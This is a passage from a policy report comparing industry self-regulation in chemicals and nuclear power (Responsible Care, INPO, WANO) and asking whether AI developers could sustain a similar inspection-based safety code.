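The first checks by outsiders were voluntary. Quality Digest reports that more than 60% of members went through a peer review in the 1990s. In 2002 the association overhauled the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the association was taking Lenox's research seriously. From 2005, members needed certification from independent auditors.

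The third-party certification that critics had wanted had no measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

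The auditors' task may explain the disappointing results. They checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, so a company with high emissions could pass if its paperwork was in order. Auditors under the White House Accord have a similarly narrow task. By the time certification began, the law also required much of what was in the original code, which left the auditors less to improve.

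### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that investigated recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman later explained their motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from this remark and describes the institute as a surprising success.

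INPO describes its methods in a chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. INPO's system works like this:

1. **Inspection.** INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts, some of them on loan from other operators, who watch the staff at work and in simulated emergencies.
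2. **Rating.** The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and INPO tells the operator's chief executive the results in person.
3. **Secrecy.** Operators may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage.
4. **Pressure.** If an operator doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's head takes it up with the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership.
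5. **Insurance.** The operators' mutual insurer sees the reports, and poor results can raise a plant's premiums.
6. **The regulator.** If INPO finds that an operator has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

INPO has rarely used its connection to the regulator. According to King and Lenox, it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

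People disagree about why operators cooperate with INPO. Claims Journal (2010) credits private peer review and chief executives' personal involvement, and says that federal authority and penalties aren't what makes INPO work. Rees, as King and Lenox summarise him, calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Both could be right, because chief executives may take INPO so seriously partly to keep the NRC from stepping in.

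### Does INPO deserve its reputation?

The usual evidence is that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer than one that often does, but running time isn't a direct measure of safety. A plant could also run longer because its managers put off repairs.

The main difficulty in measuring INPO's effect is that every American operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identify this problem in studies of self-regulation in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO may have contributed a great deal to the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

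Critics have worried that INPO made the nuclear regulator, the NRC, less active. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review of NRC files by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

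GAO also found that over two years the NRC decided not to issue about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned plant operators privately. One of them concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO has already issued a warning.

INPO officials told GAO that publishing their evaluations would make plant staff less candid and managers more defensive. They argued that operators would then aim to meet the legal minimum instead of exceeding it. The argument is plausible, and the secrecy does less harm than it would in AI because the NRC's inspectors at each plant have access to the reports. Foreign governments don't have that access, so they can't use the reports to judge whether American reactors are safe.

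Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. In 2003, INPO began a series of visits to look for this kind of damage.

### Inspections across the Iron Curtain

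The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that an accident at one nuclear plant could harm operators worldwide. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

WANO began with exchange visits between staff of Soviet-designed and Western plants. Full peer reviews followed in the early 1990s, in which engineers from several countries watched a plant's staff at work and told its managers what needed to improve. None of this required resolving the Cold War first. A Soviet operator that let Western engineers in got useful advice about its own plant and a chance to see Western plants.

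WANO's visits are the closest precedent for an AI code that builds trust between rivals, but it isn't clear how much trust WANO created. Soviet leaders were already opening up their country in 1989, which may have made the visits possible. The visits also show that operators were willing to let each other in, but they don't show that any government changed its policy because of what the visitors found.

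By design, WANO shared its reviews only with the plant's operator and its incident reports only with other members. A government worried about a reactor just across its border therefore couldn't get the review from WANO.

In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which was prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. Its operator, TEPCO, was a WANO member. WANO's reviews had focused on how well people ran a plant from day to day, and much less on whether its design could survive a flood or its staff could cope once the fuel began to melt. That October, members agreed to hold reviews every four years instead of about every six, and to extend them to emergencies and some aspects of design.

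American and Chinese nuclear operators still cooperate on safety. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include two large Chinese power companies, and the centre has helped new Chinese reactors start up safely since 2019. But INPO writes in the NRC's 2026 report that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced how much it can share with WANO.

### What separates the three cases

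| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few firms** | No: 130 to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 firms | Yes: 27 members at one count | More than 100 members, who run nearly all the world's power reactors |
| **Shared damage from one accident** | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Chernobyl |
| **Inspection** | Voluntary peer review from the 1990s | About every two years | Voluntary at first; every four years under the 2011 reforms |
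| **Sanctions** | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure on chief executives and boards, insurance costs, suspension | Mainly pressure from other members |
| **Legal backstop** | Environmental law, but no regulator behind the code itself | The NRC, which can shut a reactor | National regulators, some much stronger than others |

The count of INPO's members comes from an older report, NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

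All three industries had a disaster that hurt every company, so shared damage may explain why a code appears but can't explain why some codes work better than others. INPO differs from Responsible Care on all four of the other conditions. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of the four matters most, or whether INPO needed them all. King and Lenox think the key is sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it.

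### Does AI meet the conditions?

A code is easier to maintain among **few firms**, and AI meets this condition, at least for now. Even the Seoul commitments have only 20 signatories, and a group this small can notice who is missing from a meeting. But unlike a nuclear plant, which takes a licence and years of construction to open, a new AI developer needs no licence and may never join the group.

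An AI disaster could hurt every developer by bringing new laws, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. A smaller accident might help competitors, because customers who stop trusting one chatbot can easily switch to another. In 1979, most American households had to buy electricity from their local utility even if they distrusted its reactor.

American law also gives nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute. A similar rule for AI would give Google a direct financial interest in how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

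**Inspection.** INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Anthropic would probably not let OpenAI's engineers watch a training run, since they might learn ideas worth billions of dollars. The utilities that founded INPO faced little of this risk because they mostly served separate areas.

Competitors can still cooperate on safety. INPO reports that some American utilities now compete with each other but still share safety information, while keeping electricity market data to themselves. This separation is harder in AI, because the details of how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and what an inspector most needs to see. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step toward such cooperation in 2025, when each tested the other's released models and published the results. The tests showed how the models behaved, but not how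 well either company guarded its weights or ran its internal tests.

A permanent staff of inspectors who can't go straight back to a competitor would reduce the risk of leaks. The inspectors would also need to visit more often than every two years, since a developer can replace its best model several times in that period. Since 2014, INPO has also monitored plants' data between visits, which would suit AI better than its inspection timetable.

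**Sanctions.** Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to punish each other directly. Insurance can avoid this risk, because an insurer can charge a careless company more without any competitor having to act. But an insurer has little influence over a developer that can do without cover, and a catastrophe might cost more than insurers could pay. Congress addressed a similar problem in the nuclear industry by limiting operators' liability and making them share the cost. Such a limit also protects the companies, and leaves others to bear any damage above it.

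**Legal backstop.** The EU comes closest to having an AI equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since the European Commission can require developers to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model and can fine developers that refuse. In the United States, no federal agency has a clear power to order a dangerous model off the market. If an American AI industry body modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found that a developer was ignoring its warnings, it might have to rely on California's attorney general to enforce SB 53.
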